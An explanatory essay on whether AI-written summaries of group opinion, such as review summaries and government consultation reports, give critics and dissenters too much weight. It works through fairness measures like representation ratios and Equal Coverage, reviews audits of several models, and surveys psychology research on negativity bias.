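# Do AI-written summaries of group opinion give critics and dissenters too much weight?

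## What does it mean for one voice to weigh more than another in a group summary?

A group summary is a short text that represents what many people have said about something. Secretaries, market researchers and civil servants have long written them. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write a growing share of them. Their summaries appear under products in online shops, in inboxes after meetings, and in government reports on what the public thinks of a policy.

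A *summarizer* is a language model tasked with writing one text that represents many people's inputs. An *input* is one person's contribution, such as a review, a comment on a proposal or a critique of a draft. Because the summary is far shorter than the inputs, it leaves out most of what people wrote, and some inputs shape it more than others. An input's *weight* is how much it shapes the summary. This can mean several different things, and a complaint that critics "get too much weight" can be true in some of these senses but not others.

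### From the inputs to the finished text

In the simplest setup, someone pastes all the inputs into a model and asks it to summarize, for example, what these residents think, and the model writes the summary in one step. Large services split the job into stages. Apple has described how it produces the review summaries in its App Store. Filters first remove spam, profanity and fraud. A language model then breaks each remaining review into statements with one topic and one sentiment each, so a review that praises the design and criticizes the battery drain becomes two statements. A second model names the topic of each statement, and the system merges topics that mean the same thing. Apple then gives priority to statements on popular topics, but also selects for balance, relevance, helpfulness and freshness, and keeps the selection consistent with the app's overall ratings. A third model turns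 the chosen statements into a paragraph of 100 to 300 characters.

Nearly every stage affects how much weight a view gets. A reviewer who makes five points supplies five times as many statements as one who makes a single point. Merging turns 200 complaints about the battery into one topic, and their number then matters only if the selection stage uses it. The length limit leaves room for only a handful of points, so a rare complaint will probably be left out unless the balance criterion keeps it in. Apple does not disclose how it weighs balance against popularity, so outsiders cannot tell from its description which one the system favors. Apple's human raters judged sample summaries on safety, groundedness, composition and helpfulness. Groundedness, meaning faithfulness to the reviews, is the closest of these to a check on weight, but Apple does not describe comparing a view's share of the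 summary with its share of the reviewers.

How much each voice weighs also depends on the instruction given to the model. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) trains a model to write a consensus view under an instruction to label each opinion as agreeing, disagreeing or unclear, count the labels, and settle on "agree" if more than half of all the opinions agree. The instruction also tells the model to respect "the decision of the majority". A model instructed to list every concern would write a very different summary of the same opinions, and both would be working correctly. Even a smaller change in wording can have an effect. Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025), in *REFER*, found that models summarized opinions more fairly when the instruction used frequencies (so many people out of so many) instead of abstract probabilities. The gain was clearest in larger models.

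### Where people meet these summaries

An AI notetaker records and transcribes a conversation, then delivers a recap and a to-do list within seconds (ABC News, *AI notetakers promise easy meeting recaps, but some professionals question their use*, 2026). More than 110 million people attending Google Meet calls used Google's version in a single month, 8.5 times as many as a year earlier (Kim, *10 more announcements from Google Workspace at Cloud Next '26*, 2026).

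Amazon puts a short summary on product pages so that customers can judge "at a glance" whether an item suits them. In peer review, a summarizer can condense several referees' reports into one text for an editor. In AI-mediated deliberation, a model helps a group of citizens find out where they agree. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue in *Position* that models could do this with thousands of contributions at once, which otherwise takes teams of trained facilitators.

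Public consultations bring summaries closest to political decisions. The UK's Department for Transport runs around 55 a year, and one can draw more than 100,000 free-text responses. Horton (2026) reports in *DfT turns to AI to tackle consultation data overload* that the department's new tool cuts the analysis from months to hours. Another British tool, Consult, sorts responses to any government consultation into themes. According to *Consult* (2026), it is due to be fully rolled out across government in 2027.

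Canada has already published a national summary written partly by AI. In October 2025 its industry department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, asked the public what should go into a new AI strategy. Over 11,300 people sent more than 64,600 responses. The department's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026) describes how four language models helped sort the responses into themes, how human reviewers checked the results, and how some of the models' wording went straight into the published report. The report sets out what "respondents" wanted and feared without giving how many people held each view. The law professor Michael Geist attacked it in *An Illusion of Consensus* (2026).

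### Criticism and dissent

Two properties of an input are easy to run together. The first is *valence*: whether the input is positive, negative or neutral about its subject. A *critical* input is a negative one, however many people share it. The second is how the input stands to the rest of the group. A *dissenting* input departs from what most people said, whether it is favourable or not. The combinations look like this for an app with 100 reviews:

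| | Most reviewers share the view | Few reviewers share the view (dissenting) |
|---|---|---|
| **Critical** | 80 complain that the app crashes | 5 complain of battery drain in an app that the rest like |
| **Favourable** | 80 praise the app's design | 5 defend an app that the rest find unusable |

The five people with battery trouble are both critics and dissenters, so if a summarizer features them prominently, we can't tell from that case alone whether it favours criticism or minority views. The five defenders of the unpopular app are more informative, because a summarizer that favours criticism would give them less space, while one that favours minority views would give them more.

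Whether an opinion counts as critical or favourable also depends on what the question is about. A resident who dislikes a plan to close a street to cars would give a critical answer about the closure but a favourable one about keeping the street open. An organiser can therefore make the same opinions count as favourable instead of critical by rewording the question.

The Canadian consultation shows why criticism is not a reliable sign of a minority view. BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation* reports that, after ISED published its report, journalists searched the raw responses for keywords and found language about AI's economic benefits in 35.6% of entries and language about its harms in 34.6%. The word "privacy" can appear in an enthusiastic response, and one entry can contain both kinds of language, so these percentages show how often topics came up, not how many people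 took each side. Still, harms came up about as often as benefits, so a summary that gave the two equal space would not have exaggerated a minority concern.

### Four senses of weight

In the simplest sense, an input has weight if the summary mentions it. When outside experts advised ISED on its method, one aim was to refine the search for "meaningful minority opinions". That aim concerns whether a point that only a few people made gets into the summary.

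A summary can give a view more weight by giving it more space, meaning a larger share of the sentences or words, which anyone with the text can count. It can also do so by placing the view earlier on the page. For example, ISED listed AI adoption second among its themes and tied it to better productivity, but BetaKit found words about productivity in 21% of entries, fewer than the 27% with words about environmental harm.

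A view can take up plenty of space in a summary without affecting the overall position reported for the group. For example, the instruction in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* is to include the substantive arguments from all valid opinions, so objections may well appear in the text. But the overall position needs only a bare majority. If 21 people out of 40 agree, the other 19 have no more effect on it than a single objector would.

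Most participants ultimately care about how a summary affects the reader's decision. Evron and Schneier (2025) point out in *Manipulating the Meeting Notetaker* that AI meeting notes assign tasks and rank what was important, and that colleagues later treat them as impartial evidence. The British government's AI incubator, which built Consult, describes the ranking of themes as "the key driver of policy recommendations" in *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*. It tested the tool on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. Human reviewers left the tool's themes unchanged for 60% of responses, and their corrections to the rest barely changed the ranking. This is reassuring about common themes, but the tool could get a theme raised by only a handful of people badly wrong without changing the top of the ranking.

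A comment's effect on readers need not match the space it gets in a summary. A councillor may skim three sentences about café tables, then stop at one about an ambulance that cannot get through. Researchers have to observe readers to measure this kind of weight, because counting sentences will not reveal it.

### Forty people and one street

Five local authorities are already testing AI summaries of consultations on their development plans, with planning officers checking whether the summaries capture what people wrote. MHCLG Digital's *Stress testing an AI tool to explore its potential* (2026), from the ministry responsible for local government in England, describes the tests. A smaller, invented example shows how to calculate a voice's weight in a summary.

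Suppose a town asks 40 residents about closing a street to cars. Thirty are in favour: ten for children's safety, ten for cleaner air, and ten for room for café tables. The other ten are against, for six different reasons. Two mention deliveries, two mention access for disabled residents, two mention traffic on neighbouring streets, and two mention lost trade. One worries about ambulances, and one about a bus stop that would move. A summarizer then writes nine sentences, one for each reason.

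The opponents are 25% of the people and get six sentences out of nine, or 67% of the text. The *representation ratio* puts the two figures together by dividing a view's share of the summary by its share of the people:

representation ratio = (6/9) ÷ (10/40) ≈ 2.7

A ratio of 1 means that space matches head count, and anything above 1 means over-weighting by that standard. The ratio applies equally to a whole camp and to a single reason:

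| | People | Share of people | Share of summary | Representation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All supporters | 30 | 75% | 33% | 0.44 |
| All opponents | 10 | 25% | 67% | 2.7 |
| Each reason in favour | 10 | 25% | 11% | 0.44 |
| Each reason against with two people behind it | 2 | 5% | 11% | 2.2 |
| Each reason against with one person behind it | 1 | 2.5% | 11% | 4.4 |

Per person, opponents get six times as much space as supporters. The ratio of a group's share of the text to its share of the people has a maximum that depends on the group's size. A quarter of the people can't score above 4, even if they fill the entire text. The ratio also measures only space, which is one reason researchers have devised more formal measures of fairness.

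### Why 2.7 is not yet unfair

The summarizer in the street example followed one rule, a sentence per reason, which involves no preference for bad news. The rule removed *redundancy*, the repetition of the same point across inputs. Readers usually want that, since few would want to read ten sentences about children's safety. If the two camps traded places, with 30 people against the closure for three reasons and ten in favour for six, the same rule would give the supporters 67% of the text. Under this rule, a small group with varied reasons gets more weight than a large group that mostly agrees, whether the small group supports or opposes the closure. In the original example, the ten opponents would come down to a ratio of 1 only if the supporters had 18 different reasons, three times as many as the opponents.

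Whether that is a fault depends on what the summary is for. American agencies that draft a regulation must invite the public to send "data, views, or arguments", and must answer the significant ones. *DOCKET* (2026), a study of public comments in this process, found that industry groups wrote mainly about costs, law firms about legal authority and labour unions about safety. No single group raised the full set of concerns. Agency officials need to see every distinct argument, and the number of people who make an argument is a poor guide to its significance. The town's traffic engineer similarly needs to see all six objections, because each is a separate problem to fix.

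A councillor who wants to know whether the town supports the closure is worse off, because nine sentences with no numbers, two thirds of them hostile, could easily suggest that residents oppose it. A *tally*, an explicit count of positions made before anyone writes the summary, would add a tenth sentence reporting that 30 of the 40 are in favour. The opponents' ratio would fall only from 2.7 to 2.4, but the summary would now state the group's position correctly. The ratio alone therefore doesn't show whether the councillor has been misled.

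The same 40 inputs can also produce the opposite result. If the summarizer is told to write only three sentences and keep the most popular reasons, it leaves out the opponents, and their ratio is 0. Real summarizers also underrepresent minorities. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations? (2025)* asked participants whether they thought their view was a minority one, then gave models 1,000 opinions at a time on questions such as tariff policy. Every model represented the self-described minority less well than everyone else. This result is about dissent and doesn't show how the models treat criticism itself.

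The question is whether summarizers, as people build and instruct them, give critical or dissenting inputs more weight than the number of people behind them warrants. An answer has to specify the sense of weight and separate three possible causes of any excess: the negative tone of the inputs, the small number of people who share them, and the variety of reasons behind them.

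## How can the weight of an objection be measured?

One formal standard of fairness in summaries uses the same comparison as the representation ratio, while a newer one is based on a different count. The same summary can be fair by one standard and unfair by the other, so a finding that critics get too much weight means little unless the reader knows which standard was used.

### Matching shares of the text

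*Proportional Representation* requires the mix of views in a summary to match the mix in the inputs, so that every camp has a representation ratio of 1. If a summarizer copies sentences from the inputs, a critic's sentence and a supporter's sentence must therefore have the same chance of selection.

Today's models write their own sentences, so researchers first have to work out whose view each sentence expresses. In their tests of frequency wording, Huang and colleagues used one model to split each summary into statements that each express a single opinion. For one measure, they then labelled the statements with a classifier and compared the mix of labels with the mix in the inputs.

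Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* that this standard ignores redundancy. In their example, two thirds of the reviews are positive and mostly discuss the same two topics, while the negative third covers four. A summary can match those proportions only by repeating praise or leaving out complaints. A summary of the town's views has the same problem, with three reasons in favour and six against.

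### Counting the people each sentence covers

Li and colleagues propose *Equal Coverage* instead. It compares how much of the summary a typical member of each group could recognise as their own view. The calculation has four steps:

1. A language model splits the summary into single facts. "Residents worry about deliveries and lost trade" becomes two. Software then removes facts that repeat each other.
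2. A second, smaller model estimates, for every input and every fact, the probability that the input *entails* the fact, meaning that the fact must be true if the input is. It reads long inputs in chunks of up to 100 words and keeps the highest probability.
3. Averaging these probabilities over all the facts gives the coverage of one input. Averaging again over a group's inputs gives the group's coverage, and averaging over everyone gives the overall coverage.
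4. The score is the average distance between the groups' coverage and the overall coverage. With K groups:

Equal Coverage = (1/K) × Σ |overall coverage − coverage of group k|

Despite the name, a high score is bad. A score of 0 means that every group has the same coverage.

Suppose the entailment model makes no mistakes about the street, so every probability is 0 or 1. In the nine-sentence summary, each resident's single reason appears in exactly one sentence. Coverage is therefore 1/9 for supporters, for opponents and overall, which gives a perfect score of 0.

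A four-sentence summary might give one sentence each to the three reasons in favour and the objection about deliveries, which two people share. Each supporter's reason appears in one of the four sentences, so each supporter has a coverage of 0.25. The two opponents who object to deliveries also have a coverage of 0.25, but the other eight have zero, so the ten opponents average 0.05. Overall coverage is (30 × 0.25 + 10 × 0.05) ÷ 40 = 0.20.

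Equal Coverage = ½ × (|0.20 − 0.25| + |0.20 − 0.05|) = 0.10

Yet this summary passes Proportional Representation exactly, with one sentence in four for a quarter of the people.

A third standard disregards head count. Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, score news summaries partly on the gap between the political side with the largest share of the sentences and the side with the smallest. Here are all three standards applied to the street, along with the summary that keeps only the three most popular reasons:

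| | Nine sentences, one per reason | Four sentences, one of them against | Three sentences, none against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents' share of the summary | 67% | 25% | 0% |
| Distance from their 25% share of the people | 42 points | 0 points | 25 points |
| Equal Coverage | 0 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Gap between the two camps' shares | 33 points | 50 points | 100 points |

Leaving the opponents out entirely is a smaller error under Proportional Representation than giving each of their reasons a sentence, but under Equal Coverage it is the worst of the three options. The mismatch also appeared in real summaries of Amazon reviews, where Li and colleagues found almost no relation between the two sets of scores. For the four models they compared, the rank correlation was between −0.07 and 0.02, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no connection.

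Equal Coverage also doesn't measure whether a summary will give readers the right idea of the majority, which matters to the town's councillor. The sentence "30 of the 40 residents are in favour" doesn't follow from any one resident's comment, so it covers nobody. Adding it to the nine sentences lowers everyone's coverage from 1/9 to 1/10 and leaves the score at a perfect 0. The score would still be 0 if the sentence had the numbers the wrong way round.

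### From one summary to a tendency

One lopsided summary could be an accident. To find out whether a summarizer leans the same way again and again, Li and colleagues use *Coverage Parity*. For every input in a large collection, they subtract the overall coverage of its own summary from the input's coverage, and keep the sign. They then average these differences for each group:

Coverage Parity = (1/K) × Σ |average difference for group k|

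In the four-sentence summary, the average difference is −0.15 for opponents and +0.05 for supporters. If the summary for a second town of the same make-up had equal and opposite errors, the averages across both towns would be 0. Coverage Parity would then be perfect, even though each summary scored a poor 0.10 on Equal Coverage. The signs of the averages also show which group gains, so Coverage Parity is more useful than Equal Coverage for a claim about critics in general.

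### Thirteen models and the Amazon reviews

Li and colleagues gave models sets of eight reviews of one product and asked for a summary of about 50 words. They counted four and five stars as positive, three as neutral, and one and two as negative. The 300 sets included equal numbers dominated by negative, neutral and positive reviews.

All 13 language models over-represented negative reviews: GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, three sizes of Llama 2, two sizes of Llama 3.1, Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B, two sizes of Gemma 2, and Claude 3 Haiku and Sonnet. Eleven of them under-represented positive reviews the most, while Llama 2 70B and Mixtral under-represented neutral reviews the most. COOP, an older system built specifically for reviews, over-represented positive reviews instead.

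All 13 models over-represented the supporters on tweets about a target such as Hillary Clinton, though on news articles about a disputed claim they over-represented the articles that disputed it. A general preference for critics therefore does not explain the Amazon result.

The Amazon result also looks different after a split by majority. For six of the models, Li and colleagues separated the sets with mostly positive reviews from those with mostly negative ones. Each set then has a minority of the opposite valence, and the table gives that minority's average difference from overall coverage:

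| | Critics among mostly positive reviews | Fans among mostly negative reviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +0.019 | −0.067 |
| Llama 2 70B | −0.049 | −0.034 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.011 | −0.077 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | −0.010 | −0.047 |
| Gemma 2 27B | −0.005 | −0.076 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −0.029 | −0.065 |

Five of the six models gave dissenting critics less coverage than average, and only GPT-3.5 gave them more. But five of the six also gave dissenting fans less coverage than dissenting critics. The models favoured the majority in nearly every case, and more strongly when it was negative. The differences are modest. A difference of −0.077 is about three quarters of a fact in a summary of ten facts.

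For a product that most buyers like, Li and colleagues' breakdown supports warning shoppers that summaries from five of the six models may under-represent negative reviews. Li and colleagues instead warn shoppers that an AI summary may over-represent them.

It is harder to say that negativity causes the tilt. Li and colleagues also built summaries by picking sentences from the reviews at random, and these over-represented negative reviews too. The random summaries had a Coverage Parity of 0.008, against 0.008 to 0.022 for the language models. Random picking does not favour criticism, so some of the tilt may come from the reviews themselves. One possible reason is that negative reviews contain more points. Suppose each opponent of the street closure had raised two of the six objections instead of one. The nine-sentence summary would stay the same, but the opponents' coverage would double to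 2/9 and Equal Coverage would show a bias in their favour.

The measure also depends on the entailment model. When the team tried two other models, Coverage Parity ranked the summarizers similarly on Amazon reviews, with correlations between rankings from 0.73 to 0.94. On one set of political tweets, two of the three pairs of models showed no agreement in their rankings. There was no dataset for checking the entailment models' accuracy on reviews.

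Human judgments give Equal Coverage only limited support. On 25 summaries where the two standards disagreed, annotators sided with Equal Coverage 17 times and with Proportional Representation 8 times. But they had been instructed to call a summary fair if it mentioned similar proportions of the *unique* positive and negative opinions. That definition already discounts repetition, which is the point in dispute. The test shows that Equal Coverage matches its designers' idea of fairness reasonably well. An annotation exercise of this kind can't settle whether that idea is right, because that is a moral question.

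### Training the tilt away

If a summarizer leans toward one group, its developers can train it not to. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi, 2025) describes a method for this called FairPO. The model summarizes a set of inputs, and the software finds the groups most over-represented and most under-represented in the summary. It removes a few inputs from the first group and has the model summarize again, then does the same with the second. Of the three summaries, the model learns to imitate the one with the best Equal Coverage score and avoid the one with the worst. Training also gives more weight to examples that offset the model's current lean.

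They trained three small models, from the Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2 families. On Amazon reviews, Coverage Parity fell by roughly 80%, from 0.019–0.028 to 0.004–0.005, but Equal Coverage improved by only 14% to 26%. The models largely stopped favoring one side overall, while individual summaries remained nearly as uneven as before. A shopper, who reads one summary at a time, would notice little improvement.

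Human annotators compared 30 pairs of summaries, each with one from FairPO and one from a standard training method. They judged the FairPO summary fairer in 18 pairs and the other summary fairer in 9. Automatic evaluation showed no loss of quality from FairPO training. Simply prompting the models to be fair also reduced the tilt, but it made Gemma 2's and Llama's summaries markedly worse.

### Newer audits and other yardsticks

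Later audits cover newer models but measure other things. The news study by Huang and colleagues tested 13 open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models under-represented centrist views and over-represented partisan ones, and mid-sized models were often fairer than the largest. Since the study sorted articles by the publisher's politics, it can't show whether critical articles were better represented than favourable ones.

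*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* tested 18 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. It scored their summaries with a small model trained on people's ratings, rather than by entailment. The scores run from 0 to 1 and estimate how well a summary captures one person's opinion. For people who considered themselves in the minority, scores were up to 0.08 lower than for everyone else on tariff policy and about 0.02 lower on how AI changes people's lives. Because people can misjudge whether they are in the minority, the researchers also used software to pick out opinions with unusual content. On tariffs, the software did this separately for supporters, opponents and the undecided, to find arguments that were unusual within each group. Scores for the unusual opinions were also lower, by 0.03 to 0.04 on average, while randomly chosen groups of the same size differed by at most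 0.002. This is good evidence that the summaries represent rare arguments less well, although the scoring model agreed only moderately with human raters (a correlation of about 0.48).

Other researchers compare texts by *embedding*, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Studies of the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator from Google DeepMind, use this method to measure the weight of critiques.

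A more direct approach is to remove an input and see what changes, but redundancy is again a problem. Removing any one of the ten residents who mentioned children's safety leaves the summary unchanged, so each appears to have no weight, although together they account for a whole sentence. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2025), in *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values*, avoid this by using the *Shapley value* from game theory, which is an input's average contribution over all the combinations of other inputs that it could join. If the value of a summary is the number of distinct reasons in it, each reason's credit splits evenly among the people who gave it. The safety supporters get 0.1 each and the resident worried about ambulances gets 1. The ten opponents hold 6 of the 9 units of credit, the same 67% that counting sentences gives.

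Ye and Yoganarasimhan developed their method to pay writers for the use of their work, and it rewards rarity on purpose. An exact calculation takes 255 summaries for eight reviews and would take about a trillion for 40 residents, so they use a shortcut that groups similar inputs and treats each group as one.

An objection's weight can also be measured by tone, which on reviews gives the opposite result from Coverage Parity. Quan and Shen (2026), in *Soft Deception by Design*, scored TripAdvisor's AI summaries of 905 hotels with VADER, a program that rates the emotional charge of words from −1 to +1. The summaries averaged 0.94 and the guests' reviews 0.71, with the largest gaps at hotels with low ratings or few reviews. The two results are compatible because a summary can mention every complaint but word each one so politely that the whole text sounds positive. The complaints then have high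 coverage but may have little effect on the reader.

### Flipping the valence

All of these studies use reviews and opinions unaltered. Critics may write more than fans, give more detail or raise more varied points, and any of these could earn them more space in a summary. To isolate the effect of criticism itself, an experimenter has to change whether the inputs are positive or negative and hold everything else fixed.

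For the street, that means writing a mirror image of each of the 40 comments. "Closing the street would make the walk to school safer" becomes "Closing the street would make the walk to school more dangerous". The mirrored set has 30 opponents with three reasons and ten supporters with six. Each comment keeps its length, its level of detail and its place in the list. The same summarizer then works through both sets many times under the same instruction, because its output varies from run to run. The result is a simple subtraction:

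valence effect = coverage of the ten when critical − coverage of the ten when favourable

A summarizer that writes one sentence per reason would score 0. One that kept all six objections but only four of their six mirror images would be favouring criticism. Further rounds can separate the effects of the other two causes, the size of the camps and the variety of their reasons. Some rounds would change the size of the camps while keeping their reasons fixed, and others would change how many different reasons a camp has while keeping its size fixed.

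Another version leaves every comment as it is and reverses only the proposal, from "close the street to cars" to "keep the street open to cars", so supporters become opponents. This tests the effect of opposing a proposal, while the mirrored comments also test the effect of negative content.

Good mirror images are hard to write. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026), a method for detecting omissions, swaps one fact in a source text and checks how strongly the swap affects the source's support for an existing summary. Its rules for a valid swap would also suit a valence test. The new statement must make a different claim, keep the form of the old one and remain plausible in context. Changing only the tone is easier. *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* (2026) describes prompts that make a news article sound positive, negative or neutral while keeping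 its facts. But many complaints are statements of fact. A complaint that a card reader broke after five uses can't be made positive without changing the facts, so the experimenter has to invent a card reader that still works after five hundred.

The rewriting can also introduce bias. *Reasoning Beyond Labels* (2025) had a model flip the sentiment of messages, some in Swahili or mixed languages, and found that turning positive messages negative was harder than the reverse. Human raters marked the negative rewrites down for harsh tone or for drifting off topic, while AI judges often gave them high marks. Unusually harsh wording might lead a summarizer to emphasize a comment regardless of whether it is positive or negative. A careful test would therefore start half its pairs from real complaints and half from real praise, and have people check the rewrites.

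No one appears to have published such a test of summarizers. The nearest attempt with reviews is by Huang and colleagues, who built some sets that were 75% positive and 25% negative, and others with those proportions reversed. However, the positive and negative reviews were different texts, and the published scores are averages across the mixes.

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) came closer to measuring this, though in a task other than summarizing. Twelve models gave yes-or-no verdicts on code, forum comments and meals, either with no earlier verdicts to read or after a run of verdicts that were 90% "yes" or 90% "no". The runs shifted the next verdict toward their majority answer, and the mostly "no" runs had about 1.5 times the effect of the mostly "yes" runs. But an evenly mixed run also shifted the models toward "no", so part of the difference may be a general lean toward that answer. A model that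 must choose between yes and no also can't report both sides, as a summarizer can.

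## Why does negative information count for more with people?

*Negativity bias* is the tendency of negative information to affect people more than equally strong positive information does. It can affect a group summary twice, because people write the inputs and other people read the result. Even if a summary gives every view a representation ratio of 1, its readers could come away with a more negative impression than the inputs justify.

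Two reviews from 2001 collected the early evidence. In *Bad Is Stronger Than Good*, Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues (2001) compared good and bad events in areas from close relationships to learning, and concluded that bad events have larger, more consistent, more varied or longer-lasting effects, with hardly any exceptions. In one diary study they cite, people had lower well-being the day after a bad day, but a good day made no noticeable difference to the next.

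According to Baumeister and colleagues, many good events can still outweigh a single bad one. A summary that removes repetition takes away that advantage in numbers. The reader sees a common compliment and a rare complaint once each, so the complaint should have more effect.

Despite the review's confident title, the team did not search the literature systematically. They started from about 100 replies to an email sent to a psychologists' mailing list, and put covering many areas ahead of the strength of the evidence in each. So the review is good evidence that the bias turns up in many places, but it can't show how often researchers looked for it and found nothing.

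### Four forms of the bias

The other review, *Negativity Bias, Negativity Dominance, and Contagion* (Rozin and Royzman, 2001), separates four effects that a phrase like "bad is stronger" combines.

*Potency* means that a bad thing has more impact than a good thing of the same objective size. In one kind of experiment, researchers randomly give an object to some participants, who often want about twice as much money to sell it as the others would pay for it. But Rozin and Royzman acknowledge that they did not reliably find the effect in their own unpublished data on simple wins and losses of money.

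*Dominance* means that a mix of good and bad feels worse than the sum of its parts. Suppose that losing $100 feels exactly as bad as winning $150 feels good. The $50 difference reflects potency. If both happen on the same day, the two feelings should cancel out, but under dominance the person still feels worse off overall. Rozin and Royzman consider this the most robust form of the bias. They cite a study of character judgments in which the bias was absent when people compared wholly good descriptions with wholly bad ones, which suggests that it depends on good and bad appearing together. Group summaries usually contain both. A councillor might find the safety argument for closing a street just as weighty as the ambulance argument against it when reading each alone, but lean against the closure after reading them together.

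*Steeper gradients* means that as events get closer, bad ones come to seem worse faster than good ones come to seem better. In a 1948 experiment, rats in an alley pulled towards food at one end or away from a place where they had received shocks, and their pull rose more steeply with nearness to the shock than with nearness to the food. People also rated a pair of events, one good and one bad, more negatively when both were due tomorrow than when both were a month away. There is little other evidence for the effect. If it extends to policies, the same summary might seem worse to residents the week before the street closes than it did a year earlier.

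*Differentiation* means that people draw finer distinctions among bad things than among good ones. Rozin and Royzman collected 31 words for kinds of pain and only 14 for kinds of pleasure. Critics may therefore have more distinct points for a summary to include.

### What one bad review does to sales

Chevalier and Mayzlin (2006), in *The Effect of Word of Mouth on Sales*, studied the same books on Amazon and Barnes & Noble's website. If a book gets a bad review on one site and then sells worse there than on the other, the book's quality can't be the reason, because both sites sell the same book. Neither company disclosed its sales, so the researchers used the sites' sales rankings.

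Chevalier and Mayzlin followed 2,082 books from May to August 2003. On Amazon, a rise in a book's share of one-star reviews predicted a clear fall in its relative sales, while a rise in its share of five-star reviews had no clear effect. At Barnes & Noble, only five-star reviews had a clear effect, and the estimates for one-star and five-star reviews were about the same size. After a year the Amazon effect had disappeared, although Amazon had by then deleted reviews of at least 296 of the books. Chevalier and Mayzlin fairly conclude that one-star reviews had more impact in most of their samples, but the result is less solid than people often make it sound.

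*The Impact of Negative Reviews on Online Search and Purchase Decisions* (Varga and Albuquerque, 2023), a later study, found a large effect in two months of browsing records from a British online retailer. Each product page showed the five newest reviews, and every new review pushed an old one onto a second page that few people opened. Shoppers who arrived at slightly different times therefore saw different reviews of the same product, more or less by chance. Among those who scrolled down to the reviews, one review of three stars or fewer cut the probability of a purchase by 41.8%. Only about a fifth of visitors scrolled that far, so the product lost roughly 8.4% of its overall demand. Shoppers who saw a negative review were also less likely to keep looking for information about the product and more likely to look at substitutes.

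The 41.8% figure comes from comparing a page with five positive reviews to a page where a negative review replaced one of them. It combines the harm done by the complaint with the loss of the praise, so it doesn't measure negativity bias. To show that the complaint has more effect than the praise, the researchers would have needed a page with a neutral review or an empty space in that position.

Shoppers may also have good reason to trust complaints more than praise. Chevalier and Mayzlin point out that an author can easily post glowing reviews of their own book but cannot stop others from posting one-star reviews. Varga and Albuquerque make a similar point about fake reviews, which are mostly positive. Shoppers who discount praise for this reason are judging its source, and would discount complaints too if they knew competitors wrote them.

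### Danger and rarity

Baumeister and colleagues explain the bias as an aid to survival. An animal that misses a chance to eat can usually find another, but one that ignores a predator may be killed. Evolution would then favour animals that react more strongly to bad things, even if this causes many false alarms. In one experiment that fits this account, people had to name the colour in which a word was printed. They took longer when the word described an undesirable trait, as if its meaning had distracted them. The difference remained when the researchers controlled for how extreme and how common the traits were.

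The psychologists John Skowronski and Donal Carlston instead explain the bias as ordinary inference. An act is *diagnostic* if it helps distinguish one kind of person from another, and bad acts are often more diagnostic than good ones because even bad people behave well most of the time.

The effect can be large. Suppose that a dishonest cashier takes money from the till on 20% of days and an honest one on 1%. A theft is then 20 times as likely if the cashier is dishonest, while a day without theft is only 0.99 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 1.24 times as likely if the cashier is honest. Independent pieces of evidence multiply, and 1.24¹⁴ ≈ 20, so it takes about 14 days without theft to cancel one theft. A manager who gives a theft 14 times the weight of a day without theft is therefore not biased.

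Unlike the survival account, this account predicts that good acts will count for more than bad ones when they are more diagnostic. Skowronski and Carlston confirmed this in 1992 with judgments of intelligence, where brilliant acts are more diagnostic because stupid people rarely do brilliant things, while clever people often do stupid ones. Participants still considered a person intelligent after one highly intelligent act and three stupid ones.

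Rozin and Royzman doubt that diagnosticity fully explains why negative information counts for more. They asked a few hundred students how many lives a murderer would have to save, each time at the risk of their own, to be forgiven for one murder. The median answer was 25. Heroic rescues are at least as rare as murders and should reveal as much about a person, so on the diagnostic account each rescue should count for much more. But forgiveness depends on what the murderer owes as well as what the murderer is like. The result shows that moral debts are hard to repay, but it is weaker evidence about how people form impressions.

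### Why complaints may be more varied than praise

A third explanation concerns the information itself. Alves (2016), in *Manifestations and Consequences of Negative Information's Great Diversity*, argues that bad things differ from one another more than good things do, because for most qualities the good values lie in the middle, with bad values on both sides. A hotel room can be too hot or too cold, its bed too hard or too soft, and its breakfast too early or too late, which makes six possible complaints and only three possible compliments. Some qualities are exceptions, such as the amount of poison in a person's blood, where less is always better.

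Psychologists call this idea the *density hypothesis*. It goes back to a 2008 study by Christian Unkelbach and colleagues, which used 40 words. People rated the positive words as more similar to each other than the negative ones. *A General Valence Asymmetry in Similarity* (Koch, Alves and colleagues, 2016) extended the test to much larger sets of material. Some participants supplied their own positive and negative words, and others listed good and bad events from their lives on seven consecutive days. They then arranged the items on a screen, placing similar ones close together. Alves reports that the positive items ended up closer together in every set. In published text, the positive words from the original 40 also appeared together more often than the negative ones, both on websites and in a collection of 738 books.

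Alves, Koch and Unkelbach (2017), in *Why good is more alike than bad*, offer differences in similarity as an alternative to emotional explanations of why bad information has more impact. On this account, an unusual item holds attention because it is unlike what came before, whatever feelings it arouses. An article from Chicago Booth, where Koch works, uses the example of dentist visits, where uneventful ones blur together and a bad one stands out. The team's data give the idea some support. People sorted positive words into fewer categories than negative ones, and whether a word was positive or negative had no clear effect of its own once the researchers accounted for how similar the words were.

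Variety may matter more for group summaries than anything about human emotion. The opponents in the street example got most of the text because their reasons were more varied. If complaints are usually more varied than praise, critics will often get more of the text, even from a summarizer with no negativity bias.

These findings may not apply to arguments about a policy, though, because the experiments used only words, events, pictures and people. Rozin and Royzman also suspect that people differ more in what pleases them than in what displeases them, which would make praise from a large crowd more varied than the hotel example implies. The evidence from vocabulary is mixed. Alves cites studies that found more negative than positive words in German, Spanish and English, but an earlier review that Rozin and Royzman discuss reached no clear conclusion.

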